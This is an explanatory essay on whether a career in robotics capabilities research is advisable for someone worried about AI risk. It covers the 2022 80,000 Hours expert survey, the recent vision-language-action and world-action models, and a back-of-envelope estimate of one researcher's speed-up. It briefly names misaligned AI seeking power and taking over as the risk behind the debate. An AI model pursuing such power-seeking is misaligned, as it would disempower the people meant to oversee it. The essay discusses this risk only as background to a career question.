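# Is general robotics research a good career choice from an AI safety perspective?

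## The career question and the dispute behind it

Robotics capabilities research aims to make robots able to do more, as opposed to making them safer. Researchers teach machines to grasp objects they have never encountered, find their way through unfamiliar buildings, or get better at a job while doing it. Most people enter the field because the problems are hard and enjoyable and the machines could be useful. Some of them also believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so they also face the question of whether their own work would make one more likely.

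In June 2026, a final-year undergraduate in mathematics and computer science asked this question in *How might robotics capabilities research affect AGI*, a post on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The student was considering a career in theoretical robotics, particularly continual learning, which means methods that let a machine keep learning from experience after its initial training. The student worried that a general advance in continual learning might apply beyond robotics. AI systems without bodies also benefit from adapting as they operate and from pursuing an objective over a long period, so a method invented for a robot could bring forward far more general AI. The student had read a fair amount about AI safety, did not much enjoy the research the field most wants done, and hoped that robotics was harmless, but was willing to give up the idea if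 informed people thought otherwise.

Few people answered the student, and they disagreed. The student first posted *Is it unethical to work on robotics capabilities research* on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is often debated. One commenter thought that abuse of the research was very unlikely and that the student could do a lot of good. The student replied that the worry was instead that the methods would transfer to general AI. Another commenter said that robotics research does speed up progress toward general AI, because natural selection arrived at general intelligence by refining a design for perceiving and moving around the physical world, and asked the student to pick another career. The commenter also warned that robots would help someone rule territory without the consent of the people living there, and that it would make little difference whether the rulers were AIs or a human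 elite. The student also posted *Does robotics capabilities research accelerate AGI timelines?* on the technology forum Hacker News, under the name themasterchief. A commenter there replied that military robotics is very likely to reach general AI, because the powerful face threats to their existence.

These are short forum comments, and none of them offers evidence. The closest to an argument is the appeal to evolution, which shows that one process reached general intelligence by way of bodies. Engineers have followed a different order, building systems that wrote essays and code while robots still struggled with household chores. The student also complained of finding hardly any earlier discussion, which seems fair. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes a growing body of good technical work on robotics progress but almost nobody asking what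 that progress means for catastrophic risk.

### What an AI safety perspective is

*AI safety*, an introductory page on the EA Forum, defines its subject as the study of ways to reduce the risks that AI poses. The field includes technical alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people actually want, and AI governance, which works on laws, international coordination and company incentives. Judging a career from an AI safety perspective means asking how it affects those risks, above all the worst ones.

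The worst of them involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all the work a person could do remotely, at competitive cost. Such a system might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile* describes the central fear that advanced AI will seek power and permanently disempower humanity, an outcome usually called AI takeover. The summary also lists dangers that don't require misaligned AI, such as stronger totalitarian regimes and easier access to dangerous technologies.

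Anyone who takes these risks seriously has a simple reason to dislike faster progress. Alignment researchers have not solved their problem, legislatures and regulators take years to act, and both groups have less time if AGI comes sooner. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, calls this argument very powerful, though not always decisive, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023).

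Economists have modelled the same idea. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) is mostly about a separate benefit of going slowly, that people learn how harmful a technology is by watching it at small scale, but it also models the extra time for remedies. In the model, a technology is in either a good or a bad state, and safety research or new institutions can move it from bad to good at a rate λ(l, t), where l is the scale of use and t is time. The paper assumes that λ never rises as l rises, because harms are harder to put right once a technology is widely used. Waiting then helps through both learning and mitigation. This result depends on the assumption about λ, which is plausible for AI, but nobody has measured whether it holds.

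One reasonable argument against slowing AI progress is that computing power keeps growing whatever AI researchers do, so a slowdown today could create an overhang, a stock of unused computing power that lets progress jump once a missing piece arrives. 80,000 Hours grants that this could leave less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are still safe. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, collected this objection and many others, including that slowing down is futile, that it hands the lead to reckless competitors, and that people who avoid capabilities work miss the best training for alignment work. She was not persuaded that these objections settle the matter, and points out that scientists and governments have held back valuable technologies before, including human cloning, geoengineering and some early experiments with recombinant DNA. She also observed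 that people around her had long accepted the norm against actively speeding AI up, and dismissed only the stronger idea of trying to slow it down. A student who declines a robotics career is following the weaker norm. This choice requires little of anyone else, but it achieves much less than a moratorium, and Grace's examples mostly involve whole professions or states rather than individuals.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

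Many people who worry about AI favour differential technological development, which Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, describes as holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that make the world safer. Few of them want all technology to stop. The term goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). On this view, the order in which technologies arrive is what matters. For example, a vaccine is far more valuable if it arrives before an engineered virus than if it arrives a year after.

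Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) gave the idea its first full academic treatment in *Differential technology development*. They argue for bringing forward defensive technologies, safety technologies that make a risky technology less risky, and less dangerous substitutes, such as low-emission energy. They also argue that the approach is useless unless somebody can foresee what a technology will do and somebody can change when it arrives. They conclude that both are sometimes possible.

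Both conditions are hard for one person choosing a job to meet. A learning method that makes a robot steadier around people might count as a safety technology, but it might count as a dangerous advance when used in a general AI system. The student's difficulty was not knowing in advance which it would be. It is also not obvious that one person's career changes when any technology arrives.

The wider strategy also has doubters. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, argues for a version that concentrates on decentralised and democratic defensive technologies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defence, because it would have to work in every domain where an attacker could do catastrophic harm, but accepts that it may avert some risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that even if the world cannot agree to delay every risky technology,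 delaying advanced AI by a year might still lower the total risk, since AI is probably the largest single danger. This does not justify indefinite delay, because each further year of alignment research probably achieves less than the one before, while the chance grows that another dangerous technology emerges.

### The 2022 survey

Robotics is a special case of an older dispute about whether people who fear AI should take any job that makes it more capable. In 2022, 80,000 Hours put that question to 22 people it considered well informed. Eleven replied, on condition of anonymity, and the organisation published their answers as *Anonymous advice* in October, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. The article is now dated, and its contributors were thinking mainly of AI laboratories and machine learning in general, and hardly at all of robots. 80,000 Hours also chose people it knew to hold a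 range of views, so counting the answers doesn't show how common each view was. But the contributors' reasons apply to robotics with little change.

Expert 3 comes close to saying "never", arguing that humanity coordinates too badly to stop the most wrongly optimistic team from switching on an unfriendly superintelligence. On this view, capabilities work brings that disaster closer, which far outweighs any side benefit, such as understanding the field better or influencing colleagues. Expert 3 illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose that humanity can last five years after inventing AGI before someone destroys the world, and that some alignment problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study but ten years with one. Five years with AGI are enough to solve half the problem. The other half must be solved before AGI arrives, which takes ten years, and bringing AGI forward cuts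 into that time. The arithmetic holds only if the work is serial, with each step depending on the last, so that extra researchers cannot shorten it. Expert 3 would make an exception for advances that follow unavoidably from the most urgent alignment research, provided the team keeps them private.

Expert 5 is angrier, mostly about openness. Expert 5 argues that nobody has a plan for AGI that does not destroy the world, so it is unacceptable to publish capabilities advances, release models or code, or show off results that draw more people and money into the field. In Expert 5's words, "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." The acceptable job, in this view, is with a company that stays behind the frontier and keeps its research private. This is a hard demand for an academic roboticist, because an academic career consists mostly of publishing, and striking videos of robots at work are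 the sort of results that attract newcomers.

At the other end, Expert 10 agrees that speeding up capabilities is bad, all else being equal, but thinks the effective altruism community dwells on it too much. In Expert 10's view, one engineer or researcher usually changes little, and the skills, contacts and influence that person gains can easily outweigh the harm. Expert 8 goes further and doubts that the line between capabilities and safety is clear enough to guide decisions. Work on robustness, or on how models behave in situations unlike their training, plausibly advances both. Expert 8 lists continuous learning, which is very nearly the student's own field, among the subjects that might one day look like an essential part of AGI safety.

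Expert 8 also tried to quantify one person's contribution. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds about one part in 6,000. Expert 9 would reject this calculation, believing that a few top researchers and engineers account for a large share of all progress, and that a gifted person who moves from capabilities to safety helps twice, by slowing capabilities and speeding up safety. Both experts could be right about different people. If progress is that concentrated, the average of 1/6,000 is too high for most researchers and far too low for a few, and an undergraduate can't easily tell which group they are in.

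### Does the work attack a bottleneck?

Expert 6 offers the most usable answer in the survey. The simple view that capabilities work brings AGI closer and is therefore bad is, to Expert 6, probably right on average and barely useful as a guide. In its place 80,000 Hours printed a set of questions to ask about any particular piece of work:

- Does it chip away at a plausible bottleneck to AGI? The largest category is anything that makes it more efficient to train large models that understand the world, whether through better architectures, better training algorithms or better hardware. The effect is smaller if others are doing nearly the same work anyway, or if the result is too tied to today's systems for anyone to build on it.
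- Will it encourage others to do such work, or to spend more on training large models? Some results may instead draw people into alignment.
- What does it do to the speed of the last stretch before AGI? Heavier spending now could leave less room for a sudden surge later.
- Does it make models more useful without making misalignment more likely? Expert 6 puts the alignment of language models here, since it does little to deepen a model's understanding of the world.
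- Does it make new alignment research possible?
- How will people use the result, and who will get to see it?

Expert 6's advice depends mostly on the first question. Expert 6 would avoid work on an AGI bottleneck unless it has a clear benefit for alignment or careful safeguards, and would not accept career advancement as an excuse. If a project is meant to help alignment but also involves a bottleneck, the researcher should discuss it with others first, and will usually be right to go ahead. Work only loosely related to AGI, such as applying machine learning to a practical problem, needs less scrutiny because its effects on that problem and on the researcher's career probably matter more than its effect on AGI. Expert 6 said most academic machine learning is not bottleneck work and told students not to worry, since the vast majority of student projects do not end up mattering much.

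That seems to exempt the student only in part, because a job being in robotics doesn't settle whether the work removes a bottleneck. Helping one robot arm cope with a worn gripper is clearly loosely related work, but a method that lets any large model keep learning from its mistakes after training may well remove a bottleneck, even if its inventor tested it on a robot. The student hoped to do something closer to the second. Expert 6's distinction also rested on large models that understand the world, and roboticists have since begun to build on such models directly, so the exemption for academic work is weaker now than it was in 2022.

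### What the job does to the person

Expert 4 found considerations of similar weight on both sides and thought nobody should be confident. Their main advice was to take value drift seriously. They imagined someone who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to build skills, befriends the researchers, comes to admire the systems, and ends up agreeing that the risk is overblown, without having heard an argument that would have convinced them at the start. To guard against this, Expert 4 recommended keeping friends who worry about AI risk and continuing to read about it. They leaned towards taking a capabilities job to build skills if the person takes these precautions, and against it otherwise. They favoured taking such a job to argue for safety from the inside only if the post is very senior.

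Expert 1 had seen something like this at capabilities laboratories, where people tended to believe that alignment would be fairly easy, and attributed much of that belief to motivated reasoning and conformity. This is one person's impression, and selection may explain part of the pattern, since people who already expect alignment to be easy have less reason to avoid these laboratories. 80,000 Hours adds that colleagues sometimes change a person's mind with good arguments. Still, the warning fits the student rather well. Someone who does not enjoy alignment research and hopes that robotics is harmless has a motive to believe it is even before starting work, and a robotics group may contain few people who would challenge that belief.

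Because robots act on the physical world, they also raise issues that the 2022 survey hardly touched. A person weighing this career first has to ask what they would add that someone else would not. If that is next to nothing, their choice makes little difference to either the harms or the benefits. The next question is the student's own, whether the work speeds up general AI. They also have to ask whether it gives AI systems a physical reach they would otherwise lack, and whether it is better or worse for that reach to come early. Other questions are who could abuse capable robots, even with no misaligned AI involved, and what good the robots would do for patients, workers or anyone else. Finally, the person has to ask what else they could do, because a robotics career may do some harm and still be better than the alternatives, or may be a waste even if it does none.

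## How robots learn new tasks, and what they can do in 2026

For decades, engineers programmed each industrial robot arm to repeat the same motions at one factory station. Setting up an arm often cost several times as much as the arm itself, so companies used robots mainly for jobs that hardly varied. Much of robotics capabilities research now aims to build a robot foundation model, a single large model that learns from varied data and is meant to control many robots on many tasks. Anyone deciding whether to join this research needs to know which problems are still open, since those are where a newcomer could speed up progress.

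The leading design so far is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The company Physical Intelligence published a detailed account of one, π0.5, in April 2025. Newer models outperform it, but many keep most of its structure, and rival developers still compare their own models with it.

### From an instruction to a movement

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) started from a vision-language model already trained on web images and text to caption photographs and answer questions about them. This model, PaliGemma, has about two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), far fewer than a leading chatbot. It can pick out a pillow in a photograph but cannot direct a robot arm towards one.

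It learns that from demonstrations. Usually a person steers the robot remotely (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded movements as probable as possible, given the camera images, joint positions and instruction. Formally, it maximises the average of log π(a | o, ℓ), where a is a short run of movement, o is the observation and ℓ is the instruction. Language models learn to predict the next piece of text in much the same way. In the first phase of training, the team converted movements into text-like tokens so that one model could predict both movements and text.

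The difficulty is getting enough demonstrations. The team had about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled, two-armed robots doing housework in about 100 homes, which is very little by the standards of machine learning. So they mixed in other material:

- recordings from stationary arms in many more homes, since these arms are lighter and easier to carry around
- laboratory recordings from many types of robot, some doing unrelated jobs such as grinding coffee beans
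- web images with captions, questions or the locations of objects
- labels that break a chore into steps, such as "pick up the pillow".

In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework. That percentage does not measure how much each source contributed. The second phase concentrated on housework and added examples of people talking a robot through chores one step at a time. These made up only about 11% of the examples of choosing the next step in housework, but the model did significantly worse without them.

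The second phase also added a small, fast module for movement, which the team calls an action expert. Generating movements token by token is too slow for a robot that has to react. Predicting a single best movement can fail when people demonstrate a task in different ways. If half of them reach round a cup on the left and half on the right, the average of their movements goes straight through the cup.

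The action expert uses flow matching, which deals with both problems. During training, the computer blends a recorded movement a with random noise ω to get τa + (1 − τ)ω, where τ is between 0 and 1. The module receives the blend and learns to predict ω − a, the difference between the noise and the movement. When the robot is working, the module starts from pure noise and removes a little of it in each of ten rounds, leaving a usable movement. Depending on the starting noise, the movement can go to the left or right of the cup, but it should rarely end up in between.

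Each result is a chunk of 50 commands covering one second. Each command consists of 18 or 19 numbers that set targets for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels. Simple controllers then follow these targets, with no separate software to plan a path or check for collisions.

For a long chore such as "clean the bedroom", the same model first writes out the next step and then produces the movement for that step alone. Separating these tasks is useful because the model can learn them from different data. Web images help it choose a sensible step, while a recording of any robot picking up any pillow helps it carry that step out. Of the methods tested, the robot did worst when GPT-4 chose the steps without any training on robot data.

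Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and humanoid maker Figure's Helix also combine high-level reasoning with fast control. Figure has since released a successor, Helix 02, as Robots and Startups reported in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

Black and colleagues tested their robots in three real homes that were not in the training data, with ten trials of each chore. The robots put items in a drawer, dishes in a sink and clothes in a laundry basket, which often took two to five minutes. The team gave partial credit. When a robot had four dishes to move, for example, it earned one point for picking up each dish and another for placing it in the sink, so moving two dishes scored 50%. The team reports consistent success in all three homes.

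A separate experiment tested whether the robot followed instructions. In kitchens it had not seen before, the robot was told to move one of five objects, with the right object further away than the others. Physical Intelligence's own summary, *π0.5* (2025), reports a success rate of 83% for familiar kinds of object and 94% for kinds that never appeared in the robot training data, such as a funnel or safety goggles. The tests with familiar objects had a harder mix of destinations, a sink as well as a drawer, so the higher figure does not mean that novelty helped. When the team left out only the web data, success with new kinds of object fell to 74%. When it left out only the data from stationary robots in other homes, success fell to 31%.

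The team also varied the number of homes in the training data from 3 to 104. The model performed better with more homes, and with 104 it did about as well as a comparison model trained in the test homes. Being in an unfamiliar home no longer made these chores much harder for the robot. But all of the chores were in the training data, and the robot still made mistakes. It failed to open drawers with unfamiliar handles, its arm sometimes hid the spill it was meant to wipe, and it could get stuck opening and closing the same drawer.

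### What counts as new

Zero-shot generalisation means doing a task or working in a place that the model had no specific training examples for. Roboticists use the term whether the new thing is an object, a room, the wording of an instruction, a whole task or the robot's body. These vary greatly in difficulty, and success with one is weak evidence of success with the others. π0.5 did well with new objects and new rooms. Its successor π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, provides better evidence about new instructions, tasks and robot bodies.

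Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested their robot model, π0.7, in four kitchens and two bedrooms it had never seen. They gave it sequences of three to six instructions, and it followed a high proportion of them. It also handled indirect requests better than earlier models, such as a request to pick up the object one would use to eat soup. In a more revealing test, the team told it to put dishes in the bin and rubbish in a tub, the reverse of what robots always did in the training data. Earlier models mostly struggled with this, but π0.7 could usually do it.

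Part of the improvement comes from better labels. The team labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from one to five and any mistakes, so the model could learn from clumsy and failed attempts without copying them. When the robot is in use, the team prompts the model for quality five and no mistakes. In an experiment on folding laundry, adding lower-quality recordings could make a model trained without these labels worse, while a model trained with them kept improving. A second model can also generate an image of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, which gives the robot a target that is hard to put into words.

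The team had recorded laundry folding only on small, light arms, but π0.7 could also fold a shirt with a pair of much larger and heavier industrial arms, succeeding 80% of the time. Ten expert teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of experience but had never folded a shirt with the industrial arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited the bigger arms, instead of at the tilt that people had used on the small ones. Its training data did include the industrial arms doing other jobs, so only the combination of robot and task was new.

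**New tasks** are the hardest, and they are what most people imagine when they hear "zero-shot". π0.7 could do some short ones straight away, such as scooping rice into a cooker or wiping a pair of headphones, although nobody had collected robot data for them. It needed help with longer ones. The robot couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer just by being asked, so a person had to talk it through the job. The team then trained the part that chooses steps on those spoken instructions, and the robot did the job alone about as well as it had with coaching. Teaching a robot this way takes much less work than teleoperation because nobody has to record new movements.

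Ai and colleagues report success rates that are often above 90% on familiar tasks and 60–80% on unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot. They add that they cannot be certain which tasks are unseen because the training data is so large. For example, similar kitchen appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets.

In February 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA reported much lower numbers from a test that defined new tasks more clearly. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), Ye, Ge and colleagues count folding a black shirt as familiar if the training data includes folding a red one, but they count folding socks as new because it needs different motions. They gave a one-armed robot 20 tasks whose verbs were absent from its main training dataset, with two attempts at each.

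| Model | Full success | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| DreamZero (NVIDIA) | 22.5% | 49% |
| GR00T N1.6 (NVIDIA) | 12.5% | 31% |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 7.5% | 33% |

That is nine, five and three successes out of 40. The ranking deserves little weight because the samples are small, NVIDIA was testing its own new model, and π0.5 was by then ten months old. The fact that all three scores are low is more informative. Ye and colleagues noticed that the older designs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, which earns partial credit but rarely completes the task. The 60–80% for π0.7 comes from different tasks and a looser definition of "new", so the two sets of results do not contradict each other.

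DreamZero belongs to a newer family, world action models, which predict both what the robot's cameras will see next and the movements that would bring this about. It is built on a video generator instead of a captioning model. The reasoning is that a model can learn what a shoelace is from captioned photographs, but needs video to learn how the lace moves when someone pulls it. Most of DreamZero's failures began with a wrong video prediction, which the robot then carried out. Video also makes new tasks easier to teach. After the team added 12 minutes of footage of people doing nine new tasks, with no record of the commands a robot would need, average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. The video company Runway has taken the same approach with Praxis-1, which learns mainly from third-person video, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et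 d'action pour la robotique* (2026).

Robot models also score low on common benchmarks. A model from the Chinese company Manifold AI took first place on RoboDojo-Sim in late 2026 with a success score of only 36.05, ahead of NVIDIA and OpenAI, according to the Chinese news site 环球网 (*Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线*, 2026). On MolmoSpaces, the original π0.5 scores 20.5% and a compressed version scores 30.8%, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI (*Robotics & physical AI*).

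### The Humanoid Olympic Games

These scores may surprise anyone who has watched robots on the news. In August 2026, humanoid robots in Beijing beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre world record (Fortune, 2026), but a robot built for sprinting may be very bad at handling laundry. That April, after a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and emeritus professor at MIT, told Scientific American that seeing a robot do one thing well misleads people into thinking it has "the same general competence as a human".

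The roboticist Benjie Holson, who spent eight years at Google's Everyday Robots project, had a similar complaint about the previous year's games and wanted to see robots doing chores. He argued in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that even laundry folding was not enough, because it suits current methods and success at it does not mean they will work for everything else. In September 2025 he set five categories of everyday challenges, with bronze, silver and gold levels, and demonstrated them himself. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reported that he believed at the time that home robots were 15 years away.

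Within months, Physical Intelligence had shown first solutions to gold-level tasks in three categories and silver-level tasks in the other two. Its robot physically couldn't do the two remaining gold tasks, though a metal tool would have made one of them possible. The company fine-tuned its latest model (trained it further) on each task, and most tasks needed under nine hours of data.

This was a remarkable result, and Holson's forecast looks too pessimistic, but the robots were not generalising zero-shot. The experiment showed that a good general model can learn a specific job with little extra training. A successful video is also weak evidence of how often the robot fails. π0.7 later made a peanut butter sandwich and turned a shirt inside out with no extra training, but by then both tasks were in its training data. Holson has since posted a harder set of challenges, and nobody appears to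 have completed them yet.

Quick fine-tuning may put robots to work well before they can handle tasks they weren't trained on. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began letting other companies adapt its models to their own robots. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) describes the company as still without revenue. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes an autonomous wheel loader filling a dump truck in Utah, on a commercial job with nobody in the cab. Another firm, Almond, spent four days adapting a model until its robot could smooth the edges of parts used to build the same kind of robot.

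The companies all followed much the same process. They collected demonstrations, trained a model, tried it on the robot and used the failures to decide what to collect next. This is slow and involves people at every stage. Continual learning, the field the student on the EA Forum hoped to enter, would let the robot do much of this alone. It would therefore meet one of robotics companies' main needs, and an advance in it could matter far more than showing a robot doing another household chore.

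### Why robots lag behind chatbots

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that supports research on AI risk, concludes that a shortage of data is what limits robot learning. Computing power seems unlikely to be the limit. The research group Epoch AI found that the largest models for manipulation (handling objects) typically train with about 1% of the compute that frontier models in other domains use. It estimates that training took about 6 × 10²² arithmetic operations for π0.5 and about 9 × 10²² for Figure's first Helix, and a well-funded company could buy far more than that.

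That is probably right, though robots also need to act quickly, which discourages the use of very large models. A robot holding a full glass can't pause for several seconds before its next movement, the way a chatbot can before answering. DreamZero took 5.7 seconds to produce each chunk of movement until NVIDIA's engineers cut this to 0.15 seconds, using a long list of shortcuts and some of the best chips available.

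A better chatbot doesn't automatically mean a better robot either, because robots still lack the skill of turning an understood command into a reliable movement. The blogger ameliakmichael points out that small vision-language models are already good enough at their part, such as parsing a command, so robotics companies mostly try to scale up their own models on their own data. π0.7, for example, uses a backbone of only four billion parameters.

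### The shortage of data

Language models could learn from the vast amount of text that people had already written, but there was no comparable record of robot movements. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, which predates the newest models, adds that practice is far cheaper for a language model than for a robot, because a failed attempt at a maths problem costs almost nothing and breaks nothing. Google ran a room full of robot arms that practised around the clock, but later closed it.

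Companies are now collecting far more recordings. Xiaomi-Robotics-1, cited in *ActionCodec2* (2026), learned from more than 100,000 hours of real-world robot recordings. That is 250 times the mobile housework data used to train π0.5, though π0.5 also learned from recordings from other robots.

Robot models benefit more from varied data than from more hours of the same tasks. π0.7 still did well on short, unseen tasks when Ai and colleagues removed a random fifth of its training data, but its performance dropped substantially when they removed the fifth with the most varied tasks. DreamZero's results also suggest that variety matters. It learned from only about 500 hours of recordings on its main robot, but these came from homes, shops, restaurants and offices, and the team avoided repeating tasks. A large fleet of robots doing one warehouse job might therefore produce a lot of data that does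 little to improve a general model.

Simulation could in principle solve the problem, since a simulated robot can practise endlessly without damaging anything. But today's simulators do not reproduce the physics of many manipulation tasks accurately enough. Inference Magazine found academic examples of robots learning very simple tasks from synthetic data, but realistic settings for complicated tasks were much harder to create. It expected models that generate virtual worlds to help more with planning and coarse movement than with fine control. DreamZero suggests that such models can also be used more directly, as the base of the model that controls the robot, but its errors show that the generated physics is still often wrong.

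A good simulator would let developers make up for a shortage of data by buying more computing power. Building one takes mostly programming and physics, so AI systems that are already strong at both might do it well before AGI. Estimates of how long robots will stay clumsy should account for that possibility.

### Does a robot need human hands?

Brooks thinks today's humanoids will not become dexterous by watching videos or copying teleoperators, however many recordings are collected, because neither source contains what a hand feels. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch, with about 17,000 receptors in the skin of the hand, and the usual training methods do not try to reproduce it.

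The state of robot hardware partly supports his view. Robot hands have few touch sensors. Inference Magazine mentions one hand with 17 and another with 94. They are also weak. An average man can lift 20 kilograms or more with each hand, while the Shadow hand, whose makers bill it as the most advanced five-fingered hand in the world, can carry four kilograms. Researchers are working on electronic skins and artificial muscles, but they have to build prototypes and test them until they wear out, which even very capable AI could not do entirely on a computer.

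Damon Binder, who has examined which jobs an automated industrial economy would need machines to do, accepts that robot hands are far worse than human ones but argues that this matters little. People with numb fingertips become clumsy but can still lift a brimming glass without spilling it. People who have lost an arm can farm, weld and do construction work with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and gives almost no sense of touch. A machine often needs no hand, because an engineer can bolt a tool such as a welding torch to the arm. Binder estimates that only about a third of the tasks in such an economy need movement and manual dexterity. He concedes that today's hardware could not do a few percent of the work, especially routing floppy cables and reaching connectors that can be felt but not seen.

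The two positions are more compatible than they look, because Brooks is writing about what current training methods can teach, and Binder about what a robot's body could do if an AGI controlled it. A welder with a hook succeeds because a human mind makes up for the poor hand, and current robot models have nothing like that ability to improvise. But π0.7 makes espresso and folds laundry with two-fingered grippers, guided by cameras and the positions of its joints, so touch is less essential for ordinary chores than Brooks's argument suggests. If Binder is right, better control would make existing robots much more useful without any breakthrough in hands, and most research on robot foundation models is meant to improve control.

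## How much one researcher changes

The 2022 survey's estimate of one part in 6,000 is a person's share of the work. Their effect on progress is probably smaller, because adding people to a field speeds it up less than proportionally and someone else might well have taken the same job. A person's counterfactual impact, meaning the difference between what happens if they do the work and what would have happened otherwise, can be expressed as how much sooner robotics reaches a given level of ability.

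To roughly estimate one researcher's effect, we calculate their share of the field's effort, subtract what a replacement would have done, and estimate how long the resulting head start would last before AI does the research itself. The inputs below are illustrative, and the real figures for the field follow.

### From ten years of work to 53 minutes

Suppose robotics has 10,000 effective researchers, each equivalent to one person of average output working full time. Another average researcher adds 0.01% to the effort. Progress speeds up by less than that, because researchers duplicate each other's work and compete for the same robots and computers. A simple model of these diminishing returns makes the speed of progress proportional to N^k, where N is the number of effective researchers and k is a number between 0 and 1. If k is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about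 41% faster. For a very small addition, the percentage increase in speed is k times the percentage increase in effort, so one more average researcher makes progress 0.005% faster. After ten years, the field is 0.0005 years, or about 4.4 hours, ahead of where it would otherwise be.

Now suppose there is an 80% chance that, if this person had stayed away, someone equally good would have done the same work. Only the remaining 20% counts, which leaves about 53 minutes. The whole sum is

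speed-up = T × k × (q / N) × (1 − r)

where T is the number of years worked, q is the person's output compared with the average, and r is the chance of replacement.

A researcher with 20 times the average output and a 50% chance of replacement brings progress forward by about 1.8 days, much more than an average researcher does. Neither result changes if the problems get harder as the field advances, because researchers would meet the same problems in the same order with or without this person.

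The third step can shrink both figures. If AI takes over robotics research after four years, only four of the ten years count, and the average researcher speeds up progress by 21 minutes instead of 53. If the AI then works ten times as fast as people did, it would make 21 minutes' worth of human progress in about two minutes, so later inventions would arrive only about two minutes sooner. Any good or harm the slightly better robots did in the meantime still counts.

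The 53 minutes apply to everyone whom robots affect, and the length of time alone doesn't show how much it matters. The figure is the same for the harm and the good, so a person who dismisses the harm because their contribution is so small can't claim much credit for the patients or workers whom robots will help.

### Which input matters most

Since the inputs are multiplied together, doubling any of T, k or q doubles the answer. How much each one matters therefore depends on how far it could plausibly be from its starting value. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time from the 53-minute case, using illustrative ranges.

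| Input | Low-impact value | Speed-up | High-impact value | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of work before AI takes over | 3 | 16 minutes | 30 | 2.6 hours |
| Effective researchers | 50,000 | 11 minutes | 2,000 | 4.4 hours |
| Returns to extra effort | 0.25 | 26 minutes | 1 | 1.8 hours |
| Chance of replacement | 95% | 13 minutes | 0% | 4.4 hours |
| Output compared with the average | 0.2 | 11 minutes | 100 | 3.7 days |

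The person's own output matters most because it varies far more than the other inputs. The answer in the second worked case is 50 times the first, with output contributing a factor of 20 and replacement a factor of 2.5. But output is also the hardest input for an undergraduate to guess.

The next factors are the size of the field and replacement, which is the share of a researcher's work that others would do anyway. Replacement is easy to misjudge at the high end. Raising it from 50% to 60% cuts the researcher's estimated effect by a fifth, while raising it from 90% to 99% cuts it by nine-tenths. People who say "somebody else would do it anyway" are usually claiming a figure close to 99%, which needs better evidence than a general impression that the field is crowded.

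### How big the field is

ICRA, the flagship robotics conference run by the engineering association IEEE, gives some idea of the field's size. It reported a record 5,088 submissions for 2026. An unofficial guide to the papers, *2026 IEEE ICRA · International Conference on Robotics and Automation*, gives a slightly lower figure of 4,947 from 86 countries, of which the organisers accepted 1,882. Nearly 9,000 people attended, up from 6,200 the year before, according to Kongres Magazine's *Vienna becomes the global capital of robotics* (2026). Some of them were exhibitors, investors or students, and most of the world's roboticists did not attend.

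Counting articles suggests a larger field. ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks emerging technologies, counts 64,020 English-language robotics articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author in China, or 26% of the world total. That implies about 250,000 articles worldwide, or roughly 41,000 a year. If each researcher produced half an article a year after splitting credit among co-authors, which is only a guess, the field would have about 80,000 researchers, and the average person's speed-up would be under seven minutes.

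So 10,000 is probably too low for robotics as a whole. It makes more sense for a narrower goal, such as getting robots to handle tasks they were never trained on. Only a few hundred people may be working on some parts of that goal. A researcher in a small subfield does a larger share of its work and so speeds up that subfield more, but using the subfield's headcount to estimate their effect on all of robotics would greatly exaggerate it.

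The field is also growing quickly. Submissions to robotics journals rose by 26% in 2023 and 31% in 2024, according to Robohub's *Surviving the paper deluge*, although part of the rise may come from AI writing tools. Growth reduces one person's contribution because their share of the effort falls each year and a larger field would later need less time to do the same work. If the number of effective researchers grew from 10,000 by 20% a year for ten years, the 53 minutes would fall to about 14.

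### What the money pays for

Robotics companies raised a record $40.7 billion in 2025, or 9% of all venture funding, according to *State of Venture* (2026), a review of the year by CB Insights, which tracks private companies. The total covers companies developing robot hardware or software, and includes only deals in which investors bought shares. CB Insights also reported in *The State of AI Report* (2026) that robotics accounted for 11.4% of all AI deals that year, more than any other category.

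Other counts are much lower because they define the field differently. Javaheri (2026), in *Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends*, counted $27.6 billion across 1,009 deals using data from the research firm PitchBook. The investment firm F-Prime, in *State of Robotics 2026* (2026), counted $20.4 billion for American, European and Israeli companies only.

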